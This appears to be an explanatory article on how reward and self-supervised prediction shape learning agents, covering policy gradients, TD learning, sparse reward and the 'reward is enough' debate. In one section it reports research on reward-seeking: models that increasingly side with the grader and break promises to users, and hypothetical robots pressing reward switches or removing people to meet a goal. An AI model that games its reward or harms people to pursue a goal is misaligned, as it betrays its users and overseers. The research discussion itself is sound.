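# Roles of reward and self-supervised prediction in how learning agents acquire behaviour

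## Agents, reward and self-supervised prediction

A learning agent is a system that receives observations, chooses actions, and changes how it chooses as it gains experience. Examples include a rat, a program that plays Go, and a language model that browses the web and writes software for its user. Artificial agents get most of their behaviour from two training signals, reward and self-supervised prediction. Reward is a single number that scores what the agent did. Self-supervised prediction trains the agent to forecast part of its own data, such as the next camera image or the next word, and uses no such score. Many modern agents learn from both signals, often inside one neural network, which makes it hard to tell which signal produced which behaviour. Most of the vocabulary for studying this question comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward.

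### A rat in a maze

An example maze has a corridor that leads to a junction. The left arm leads to a second junction, with box A on its left and box B on its right. The right arm leads to a third junction, with box C on its left and box D on its right. Box B contains food. The runner can be a rat or a small robot with a camera, and everything below applies to both.

The rat is the agent and the maze is its environment. An observation is whatever the rat senses at a given step. It usually contains less than the full state of the environment, which includes where the rat and the food are. The two far junctions look the same from inside, so a rat that relies only on its current observation cannot tell them apart. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls this perceptual aliasing, where one view of a door could match many places, each of which may require a different action. The rat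 can resolve the ambiguity by using the history, meaning all the observations and actions so far. For example, if it remembers turning left, it knows which junction it has reached.

A policy is the rule that maps the history to the next action, usually by giving each action a probability. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of action aₜ at time t given the history hₜ and the task g. In artificial agents the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Murphy distinguishes two changes that are both commonly called "learning". The agent's internal state changes at every step, as when the rat registers the turn it has just made. The weights change more slowly, and they store lasting tendencies such as a preference for left turns.

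Let the reward be 1 for entering B and 0 for everything else. The return is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rat goes down the corridor, left, then right into B, and only the last of these three actions earns a reward. The return is then 1 at the last choice, 0.9 at the first junction and 0.81 at the start. A two-step detour would reduce the return at the start to about 0.66, so discounting favours short routes without a separate rule about speed.

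A value function estimates the return to expect from a state, or from an action in a state, under a given policy. For example, if a rat chooses between paths with equal probability at every junction, it reaches the food from the far left junction half the time, so that junction has a value of 0.5. The first junction has a value of 0.9 × ½ × 0.5, or 0.225, and the far right junction has a value of zero. If the rat later heads for B every time, the value of the far left junction rises to 1 and that of the first junction to 0.9, even though the maze is unchanged. The first junction gives no reward itself; its value comes from what it leads to, which the agent has to learn.

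### Learning with and without a model

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats the policy, the reward and the value function as standard parts of a reinforcement-learning system and a model of the environment as optional. Agents without such a model are called model-free, and they adjust the policy or the value function directly from experience. After a maze run that ends in food, for example, a model-free agent makes the turns it took more probable, as policy-gradient methods do, or raises its estimate of their value. It can learn to turn left and then right without representing where the right arm leads.

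A model-based agent learns what its actions lead to. For example, it learns that turning left at the first junction leads to the far left junction, that turning right there leads to B, and that B has food in it. A learned predictor like this is called a world model, and Zhu describes two main ways to use one. The agent can plan by simulating the four routes in the model before it moves and taking the best one. Or it can practise by generating imaginary runs and training an ordinary policy on them, so that it needs no lookahead when it acts.

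Planning and model-free rats behave differently when the food moves. Suppose an experimenter moves it from B to C, then places the rat in C so that it eats there without running the maze. A planning rat can go right and then left on its next run. A purely model-free rat goes to B, finds nothing, and needs more runs to unlearn the old habit and find the new route by chance, because eating in C involved none of the turns whose values it stores. However, an agent that plans with a model can plan confidently on a mistake in it. Zhu warns that practice in a model depends on the model's accuracy, especially for runs unlike those in the training data.

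### Data that supply their own targets

Ordinary supervised learning needs people to label the examples. In self-supervised learning, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it, the supervision comes from the data themselves. Training hides part of the data, has the network predict it, compares the prediction with the hidden part, and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction is closer.

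As a robot films its way down a corridor, a network predicts the next camera frame from the frames so far. The real frame arrives a fraction of a second later and serves as the answer, so training requires no human labels and no reward such as food. Predicting well still takes a fair amount of knowledge, for example that walls slide past at a rate that depends on their distance and that a junction widens as the robot approaches it. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) makes the same point about still photographs, where a network cannot fill in a hidden region just by extending the nearest pixels.

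The network's predictions are much more useful for planning if it also receives the robot's action. Zhu distinguishes a model that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action, p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), from one that predicts it from past observations alone, p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ). If the observation-only model is trained on a robot that turns left half the time, it will give each arm a probability of one half at the first junction. That forecast is correct but doesn't help the robot decide where to go. The model with actions predicts the left arm if the robot turns left and the right arm if it turns right, so a planner can use its predictions to choose between them.

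The other standard case is predicting the next word. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The rat turned left, then right, and found the", it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. If the next token is "food" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.39. Changing the weights so that the probability rises to 0.5 halves the error to about 0.69. Training repeats this process over a very large body of text. Predicting one token at a time is enough to model whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) describes the usual method across many kinds of data as large-scale training of this sort on raw data, followed by further training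 for a particular use.

### Predicting observations, reward and actions

People use "prediction" for forecasts of observations, of reward and of actions, and a good deal of confusion follows.

A forecast of observations concerns what the environment will do. The next frame is the plain case.

Every value function predicts reward, so even a model-free agent predicts something. If the food is permanently removed from the maze, a value function can only learn to predict zero, while the frame predictor learns as before. Value learning therefore counts here as learning from reward, although fitting a value function and fitting a frame predictor can be mathematically similar.

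A network trained to predict an agent's actions learns to imitate that agent. Suppose we record a few hundred runs by a rat that knows the maze, then train a network to give high probability to each turn the rat took next. This is behaviour cloning, and its training objective is to maximise the sum of log π(aₜ | hₜ, g) over the recorded actions. The trained network is already a policy, so it can choose a robot's turns directly. A network that predicts frames needs a planner, or some other way of using its predictions to choose actions, before it can control the robot.

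One network can learn to forecast actions and observations together. A recording of an agent at work alternates between what it saw and what it did, and Zhu splits the probability of each step accordingly:

p(oₜ₊₁, aₜ | hₜ, g) = π(aₜ | hₜ, g) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g)

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. A network trained simply to continue such recordings learns both.

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction consists of predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, so it is an action rather than the world's response. He is right about the tokens the model itself will produce, but a conversation transcript also contains the other party's replies, and the training text is full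 of events followed by their consequences. The model has to predict these too. Learning to predict written consequences may not enable a model to predict real ones reliably, and Zhu notes that standard language training does not guarantee this for unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons. Sutton also complained that a language model does not change when events surprise it, but this objection concerns when the weights change and would apply whatever the model had learned to predict.

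Mixing up actions and observations can also cause errors of inference. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A sequence model trained on the expert's records, with no note of where the prize was, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. When the model itself chooses, it picks a box at random and then infers from its data that the box contains the prize with probability 1, although the correct probability is one half.

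Unlike the expert, the model chooses without knowing where the prize is, so its own choice is no evidence of the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the agent's own actions as interventions, which do not change its beliefs about hidden facts, and learning only from the observations that follow. In symbols, P(prize | a) = 1 but P(prize | do(a)) = ½, where "do" marks an action that the agent set for itself. The problem does not arise if the agent can see where the prize is before it chooses.

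### Three routes from a signal to behaviour

A signal can shape an agent's behaviour by changing the network's weights, the experience the agent collects, or the action it chooses at a given moment.

| Route | Reward | Self-supervised prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Eating in B makes "left, then right" more probable on later runs. | Forecasting frames trains the visual part of the network to pick out walls and openings, which the policy then uses. |
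| Experience collected | The rat keeps going back to B and gathers almost no data about C and D. | The rat heads for the arm where its forecasts fail most, treating the error as a reward that it computes for itself (an intrinsic reward). |
| Choice at the moment of action | A planner compares the food it expects in each box and picks B. | A planner works out where each turn leads before making one. |

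Both entries in the bottom row describe the same planner, which needs both because forecasts alone would give it four destinations and no reason to prefer any of them. The middle row describes the effect that is easiest to overlook, in which reward shapes the world model without being part of its training objective. For example, a rat that always runs to B will end up with an excellent world model of the left arm and a poor one of the right.

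In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the routes experimentally for planning. They used MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model and searches through possible sequences of moves inside it, and let the search act along only some of the routes. On their scale, 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full program, and the figures are medians across eight tasks, including Atari games, Go and simulated robots. A baseline that looked only one step ahead in the model reached 46.7%. Deeper search raised this to 68.5% when used only to compute targets for the weights, and to 66.7% when used only to pick moves, and therefore experience, during training. Using it for both gave 90.3%. Search at test time accounted for the rest, with a small gain on most tasks and a crucial one in Go and in Acrobot, a swinging-pendulum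 problem.

The policy had therefore already gained most of the benefit of planning before the test began. The result does not show what would happen without prediction, because even the baseline used a learned model, and MuZero's model learns by predicting rewards, values and its own policy. It is not trained to predict observations. When Hamrick and colleagues added an objective for predicting them, the model became slightly more accurate and the overall pattern stayed the same.

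An even simpler test isolates the choice made at the moment of action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the original MuZero paper, trained a single network and then ran it with different amounts of search. The weights and past experience were the same in every run, so any difference in play came only from how the agent chose its actions. Longer searches improved play far more in Go than in the video game Ms. Pacman.

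We can examine the role of reward or prediction in a behaviour by asking which parts of the behaviour would disappear if that influence stopped acting along one route while the rest of the agent stayed the same. The claim that an agent learned something without reward often applies only to its weights. For example, a robot trained to copy a food-seeking rat's recorded runs goes straight to B, and reward never changed the robot's weights. But the recordings lead to B because the rat was hungry. Much the same is true of a language model trained on human writing, since the people who wrote the text were mostly trying to get something done.

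## What a reward signal can and cannot teach

A reward is one number, while a policy network may have billions of weights, so learning from reward requires a rule that turns the number into a change in each weight. The two standard rules are the policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly, and temporal-difference learning, which adjusts a value function.

### The policy gradient

In the simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, the agent first acts out an episode, such as one run through the maze, and collects its return G. For each action the agent took, the algorithm works out which way to move every weight to make that action more probable. It multiplies these directions by G and moves the weights accordingly. On average, this climbs the slope of the expected return J:

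∇J = E[ G × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each weight, E is the average over episodes, and the sum runs over the actions in the episode.

Suppose the rat stands at the far left junction, where a right turn leads to the food in B (return 1) and a left turn leads to A (return 0). Its policy has a single weight θ and turns right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so p = 0.5 when θ = 0. The gradient ∇ log π is 1 − p for a right turn and −p for a left turn. Starting from θ = 0, if the rat turns right, the update is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, which with a step size of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62. If it turns left, the update is 0 × (−0.5) = 0, so θ stays the same. The average update is 0.25, which equals the slope of the expected return at θ = 0.

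Most implementations first subtract a baseline, usually the return the agent expected, and the result is called the advantage. If the rat expected 0.5, a right turn has an advantage of +0.5 and a left turn −0.5, and the update is +0.25 either way. The average update is still 0.25, but the rat now learns from its failures too, and the updates no longer vary between 0.5 and 0.

The formula doesn't describe how the maze works, so the method needs no world model. The probability of an episode depends on the agent's choices and the environment's responses, but the responses don't depend on the weights, so their terms drop out when we take the gradient.

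*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for a language model, with each token as an action and one reward for the whole answer. Every token in a correct answer then gets the same credit, including the useless ones. Training can separate useful tokens from useless ones only over many attempts. Useless tokens appear about as often in wrong answers as in correct ones, so their updates cancel out.

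### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Temporal-difference (TD) learning gives more specific credit. It compares the value of a state with what the agent finds one step later:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the estimated value of the current state, and δₜ is the TD error, which is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse. The algorithm then moves V(sₜ) a fraction of the way towards the new estimate.

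All values in the maze start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half of the error. On the first successful run, the food produces an error of 1, and the value of the far left junction rises to 0.5. On the second, the rat's move from the first junction, worth 0, to the far left junction, worth 0.5, produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before the rat reaches the food. Over repeated runs, value spreads backwards from the food to the choices that lead to it. Once the values have settled, the food produces no error, and removing it produces an error of −1.

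*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes the same pattern in the brain. Dopamine neurons in monkeys fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the burst came at the light or sound, and the juice itself had little effect. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment it was due. The firing tracked the difference between the reward the monkey got and the reward it expected, much as δ does. Such recordings can't by themselves show that the brain uses this signal to learn.

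A TD error can also replace the return in the policy gradient, a combination called actor-critic. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) analyses this method for language models that get a reward only at the end, where each token's credit is the change it makes to the probability of success. In the maze, a rat that turns at random has a 1 in 4 chance of food at the first junction. A left turn raises the chance to 1 in 2, which gives a credit of +0.25, and a right turn lowers it to zero, which gives −0.25.

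### When success never comes

Both rules need some success to learn from. Suppose an agent chooses among 4 actions 10 times in a row, and only one sequence earns a reward. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so random behaviour finds the right one about once in a million episodes. Until then every return is zero, so every policy-gradient update is zero and the agent learns nothing. TD learning has the same problem if the values started at zero, because every TD error is then zero too. Scoring failure as −1 would hardly help, since a constant score gives updates that point in random directions and average out to zero.

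The wait for a successful attempt shrinks quickly as the policy improves. *E3-TIR* (2026) considers an agent that has to make ten correct tool calls in a row and gets each one right half the time, so it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed about a third of the time. An agent that can already do part of the task can therefore learn from a reward that a beginner would earn too rarely to learn from.

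In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solved REINFORCE exactly for an agent that makes a series of moves and gets most of its reward for ending near a target. The number of moves before the reward barely affected training time, which grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the squared distance between the agent's initial endpoint and the target. By their formula, an initial endpoint six target-widths away instead of four makes training several thousand times longer, if the target's width includes the blur from the agent's random exploration. The agent learned to reach the target first and refined its route later.

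This fits with the ten-step calculation. Many different routes reach the target in Vastola and Rajan's task, whereas each extra step in the calculation divides the share of rewarded sequences by four. In both cases, learning is hard because only a small share of behaviour earns any reward. Vastola and Rajan also found that when the situation varied a lot between episodes, training time grew polynomially, which is far slower than exponential growth, even though the reward was unchanged.

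Language models have the same problem. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts one task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage" based on how its score compares with the group's average. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) explains that if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and there is nothing to reinforce. *Knapsack RL* (2025) calculates that a task with a 1% success rate needs 100 attempts on average before the first non-zero update, and 229 for a 90% chance of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. The engineers stabilised the training run, but the average reward stayed flat and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs.

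*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests several methods proposed for training when no attempt earns a reward. A small language model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes, a task it never solved at the start. Plain policy-gradient training failed completely, as did three methods meant to help by scoring intermediate steps or encouraging varied answers. Two of these three estimate a step's value from how often attempts succeed after it, so they also have no signal when every attempt fails. All four methods worked on a smaller graph that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

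Adding easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, to the training data eventually let the model solve the large ones. The choice of easy task mattered, because training with two-branch graphs taught the model to try two branches and then answer, which is useless when there are ten. Prakash and Buvanesh also used step scores from stronger models that could solve the large graph, and this gave a non-zero signal about half the time. The small model still failed, so some signal is necessary but not enough. Another remedy is intrinsic reward, which the agent receives for exploring.

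### Counting the bits

Information theory makes the limit more precise. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per episode. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that this peaks at exactly 1 bit when p is 0.5. One success in eight attempts gives 0.54 bits per attempt, and a success rate of 0.01 gives about 0.08. In the ten-step task a random agent gets about 0.00002 bits per episode. Picking out one sequence in 1,048,576 takes 20 bits, so at that rate it needs roughly a million episodes, in line with the earlier calculation.

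Observations carry far more information than rewards. A single greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, holds 56,448 bits before compression. In a 2016 keynote, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared unsupervised learning, which he later called self-supervised, to a cake, supervised learning to the icing, and reinforcement learning to the cherry. He estimated that predicting the input provides millions of bits per sample, human labels provide 10 to 10,000 bits, and reward provides a few bits on only some samples.

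Toby Ord made a similar estimate for language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Next-token prediction gives a model about 3 bits per token for most of its training. In reward training, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or perhaps a million on the longest agent tasks, before it receives less than one bit of information about whether it was right. Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that graded rewards for partial success could raise the limit for reward training somewhat.

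In *Bits per sample*, Patel explains the gap using an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that has to continue "The sky is". Supervised training gives the model the answer, "blue", which provides about 17 bits of information. Reward training lets it guess and then marks the guess wrong, which provides about 0.0002 bits.

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman bounds how much a policy-gradient learner can learn about the reward function from one episode. A REINFORCE update is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the advantage. Given the agent's history, only the advantage depends on the reward function. An episode therefore can't teach the network more about the reward function than the advantage contains, however large the network is. In one of his experiments, 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits.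 As expected from the bound, training a small add-on of about 3 million weights worked as well as training all 8 billion. Schulman limits the claim to policy gradients, since an agent that also learns to predict its observations could learn much more per episode.

The main reply is that most of the information in observations is useless for acting. A robot that predicts its camera images has to model the stains on the walls, but to reach food it only needs to know which way to turn. Reward carries little information, but all of it is about what works. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) uses this to explain why reward training can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, whereas ten updates of next-token prediction would achieve almost nothing.

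Morris and colleagues froze a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained an add-on of just 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, on school maths problems. Reward training raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 numbers, reward training reached 95% and supervised training 84%. They argue that supervised training does worse because a worked solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so the network also has to use capacity to learn wording and style.

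But school maths can't be stored in 26 bytes, so the model must already have known nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues note that this model family may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The experiment shows that reward is very good at selecting among abilities a network already has. It gives no reason to think that reward could have built those abilities with anything close to 26 bytes, and *How Can LLM RL Work* also concedes that reward can't teach a model language from scratch. The bit count and the reply to it are both right, but they apply to different stages of learning.

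### Is reward what the agent aims at?

So far reward has been something that changes weights. People also talk about it as something the agent wants, which is a separate claim. Suppose box D contains a switch that sets the robot's reward to 1 without any food. Would a robot trained to fetch food go for the switch? Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. He argues that training probably won't produce one, for these reasons:

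1. Reward acts on the policy by changing its weights. It makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and none of this requires the network to represent reward.
2. An update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action. A robot that earns reward for binning rubbish was probably processing rubbish and bins at the time, so it gets better at finding rubbish and binning it. The update can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot is already having them.
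3. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't single out those that want reward. In training, a robot that cares about binning rubbish scores just as well. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, and most humans don't aim at that.
4. A clever robot that already cares about rubbish has a reason to leave the reward button alone. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.
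5. Theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent explores thoroughly enough to find it. A real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

Turner expects capable agents to care somewhat about reward, but not as their main goal. He accepts that an agent which hits a reward button by accident early in training would learn to hit it again, so he proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what the button does.

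The first premise holds for policy gradients. The return multiplies the gradient after the episode is over, and the network need never receive it as an input. The training algorithm climbs towards higher expected reward, but the policy it produces isn't necessarily trying to do the same. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) points out that this difference is clearest in an agent whose training has ended, because it goes on choosing actions after reward has stopped changing it.

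A planner that predicts the reward of each route and picks the highest, by contrast, aims at reward, or at least at its own forecast of it. If its model correctly includes the switch in box D, nothing in this procedure favours the food. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected along these lines, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradients.

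The second premise is weakest for language models, because they are trained on a lot of text about reward, graders and AI training before they receive any reward. They can therefore already produce thoughts about the grader, which an update can then strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and has since said that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he believed then.

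Selection may also favour reward-seekers more than the third premise allows. A habit of working out what the grader rewards helps in every task that has a grader, whereas a habit of binning rubbish helps only in tasks that involve rubbish. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of this. In the model, if thinking about the grader gives some advantage and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, training on a wider variety of tasks makes it more likely to prevail. The model makes many assumptions, including that getting better at the task itself does not help the grader-focused approach, and the paper presents it as a source of hypotheses to test.

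The strongest evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model at different stages of a reward-training run that included no safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

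With the early snapshot, the copies broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, compared with 87% and 9% with the late one. The model's beliefs about the grader had come to affect its behaviour much more over the course of training. Across 14 other coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, while its preferences between the other parties changed relatively little.

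This is a problem for anyone who took Turner to have shown that reward training won't make models care about what gets rewarded, but it doesn't settle the question he asked. The late model broke its promise to finish the task, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. To test Turner's claim directly, someone would have to offer a model a reward for leaving the task undone and see whether it accepts.

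## The claims that reward is enough and that prediction is enough

Reward can shape an agent without becoming what the agent aims at. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, including Sutton, suggest that reward may explain all intelligent behaviour. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have a rival theory, active inference, in which an agent needs no separate reward because it acts to make its own predictions come true.

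### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward in the agent's environment. Their main example is a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. To do this well, it has to recognise good nuts, collect them, choose where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and bluff other squirrels about where they are. The squirrel gets no separate reward for remembering or bluffing, but it would go hungry without these abilities.

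"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, as its engineering example. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, shapes, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all these skills in one system and discovered new openings. When applied to chess, the same method produced a different set of skills.

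The argument has three premises:

1. Rich environments demand many abilities. Even a dull reward, such as +1 for each round pebble, could lead an agent to study the tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help.
2. An agent that maximises reward well in such an environment must have the abilities it demands.
3. Trial-and-error learning can find such an agent.

Silver and colleagues present the claim about trial and error as a conjecture. They do not guarantee how much experience learning would take, and they accept that one can construct environments in which it fails.

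They then apply the argument to abilities that seem to need something besides reward. They define knowledge as any information inside the agent, including its predictions of future observations. Some knowledge has to be innate, since a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it can learn anything about lions. The agent must learn the rest, because the world contains far more than the agent could store in advance. An early human, for example, would have needed to know about polar bears if born in the Arctic, or about lions if born in Africa. This shows that a reward maximiser has to learn a great deal, but not that reward is the signal that teaches it.

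"Reward is Enough" treats generalisation as something that happens within one long life. A fruit-eating animal may come across a new tree every day, so it keeps eating only if it can apply what it learned from earlier trees. The paper considers behaviour cloning too narrow an account of imitation because it needs a record of the teacher's actions. A baby watching its mother has no such record and must work out which of its own movements match hers. The paper speculates that reward could drive this broader kind of learning, which experiments on agents trained at scale could test.

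Silver and colleagues leave the learning algorithm open, though their paper's title can be misread as saying that an agent needs no training signal except reward. They say that an effective agent may use other signals from its experience, and they mention agents that predict observations and then plan with the predictions. A robot that learns mostly by forecasting camera frames fits the hypothesis, provided that the forecasts help it earn reward. LeCun's point that reward supplies very few bits therefore does not refute the hypothesis, which is about what abilities are for. A predictive loss could still account for most of the changes to the weights.

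*Reward is Enough* rejects prediction on its own because a forecast gives no principle for choosing an action. It also argues that recorded data would probably not be enough, since a large dataset of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. McGill University lecture slides on the paper add that the world may be too complex to model without goals to focus the modelling, and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

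### Can a reward express every goal?

Sutton had earlier proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Silver and colleagues distinguish this from their claim that reward is enough in a footnote. The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express, while their claim is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one reward. Even if some unusual goal might be impossible to write as a reward, a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger could still become clever.

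Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. A reward that depends only on the agent's latest observation and action can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

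- **Completeness:** given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

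The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Putting the same experience t in front of two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. The value u of a history then has the same form as the return, except that the discount can vary with the experience:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h means experience t followed by history h.

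Suppose we want the rat to alternate between the left and right arms of the maze, so that after each run it prefers the other arm. No factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference, so a reward based only on the latest step cannot express this goal. A reward that also depends on a record of the previous run can. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough.

The independence axiom is a bigger problem. Suppose a delivery robot has to make as many deliveries as it can while keeping average damage to at most 1 unit a day. A fast route gives 10 deliveries and 2 units of damage, and a slow one gives 4 deliveries and 0.5 units, so only the slow route is within the limit. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the robot at home half the time. The fast route then averages 5 deliveries and 1 unit of damage, which is within the limit, and the slow route averages only 2 deliveries.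 The fast route is now preferred, so the goal violates independence.

Bowling and colleagues make the same argument with a different example and conclude that such constraints do not always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the axioms are too strict, since a limit on average damage is an ordinary thing to want. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, raise a similar worry about completeness. Someone may be unable to compare happiness and justice, which differs from being indifferent between them, but writing down a reward forces a comparison.

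Silver and colleagues propose that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of an animal's many objectives, such as dealing with hunger, thirst and pain. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that weighted sums cannot select some compromises. Suppose one route scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, the third route always gets 4 and one of the other two always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise. A strict priority, with safety first and food only to break ties, also violates continuity.

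But a single number can combine two scores in other ways than a weighted sum. A reward given at the end of the run and equal to the lower of the two scores would select the compromise. This method can't represent strict priorities in general, but probably few animals have them, since a squirrel that always put safety first would never leave its nest.

Vamplew and colleagues make a better argument about adaptation. An agent that sees only a combined reward cannot tell how much of it came from food and how much from water, so it has little basis for changing its behaviour when it stops being hungry and becomes thirsty. An agent that tracks the two separately can switch at once. This is a real weakness of learning from the combined reward alone, but an agent that also predicts its observations could know where the water is, and Silver and colleagues allow for such agents.

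Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward can account for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that evolution, which optimises only for reproduction, produced animals with many objectives. But they still argue that designers would do better to build in several objectives from the start, partly for safety. They compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI consumes all available resources to make paperclips. This danger is a good reason not to build a pebble collector, but it assumes that a simple reward could make one highly capable.

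### Objections to the premises

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the reward-is-enough hypothesis circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, so the conclusion that maximising reward requires intelligence is unsurprising. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property.

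An agent that maximises reward well must have the abilities its environment demands. This premise is close to true by definition, which limits what it can show. If finding nuts in a forest takes memory, a squirrel that finds them has memory, but we can't learn from the definition whether the forest demands memory. In a maze whose two arms have identical junctions at their far ends, a rat that may have to fetch food from either arm needs to remember its first turn. If we paint the junctions different colours, the rat can react to what it sees instead. We can test whether an environment demands memory by building agents without it and measuring how much reward they lose. Whether competence also demands a world model is a harder question, which a theorem addresses.

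Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, disputes the premise that rich environments require the abilities Silver and colleagues list. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and so learns, among other things, to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. This would still take perception, planning and motor control, so the robot would be intelligent in a way, but it wouldn't need the social skills that Silver and colleagues expected. We can't tell from a reward which of several successful strategies an agent will use.

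Roitblat raises a more serious objection to the premise about trial and error, arguing that reward only selects among behaviours that already occur and cannot create new ones. A mouse thrown into a cave, for example, doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a representation of the board, the possible moves and a method for searching through them. MuZero learned its own model, but its designers still supplied its search method and set of actions.

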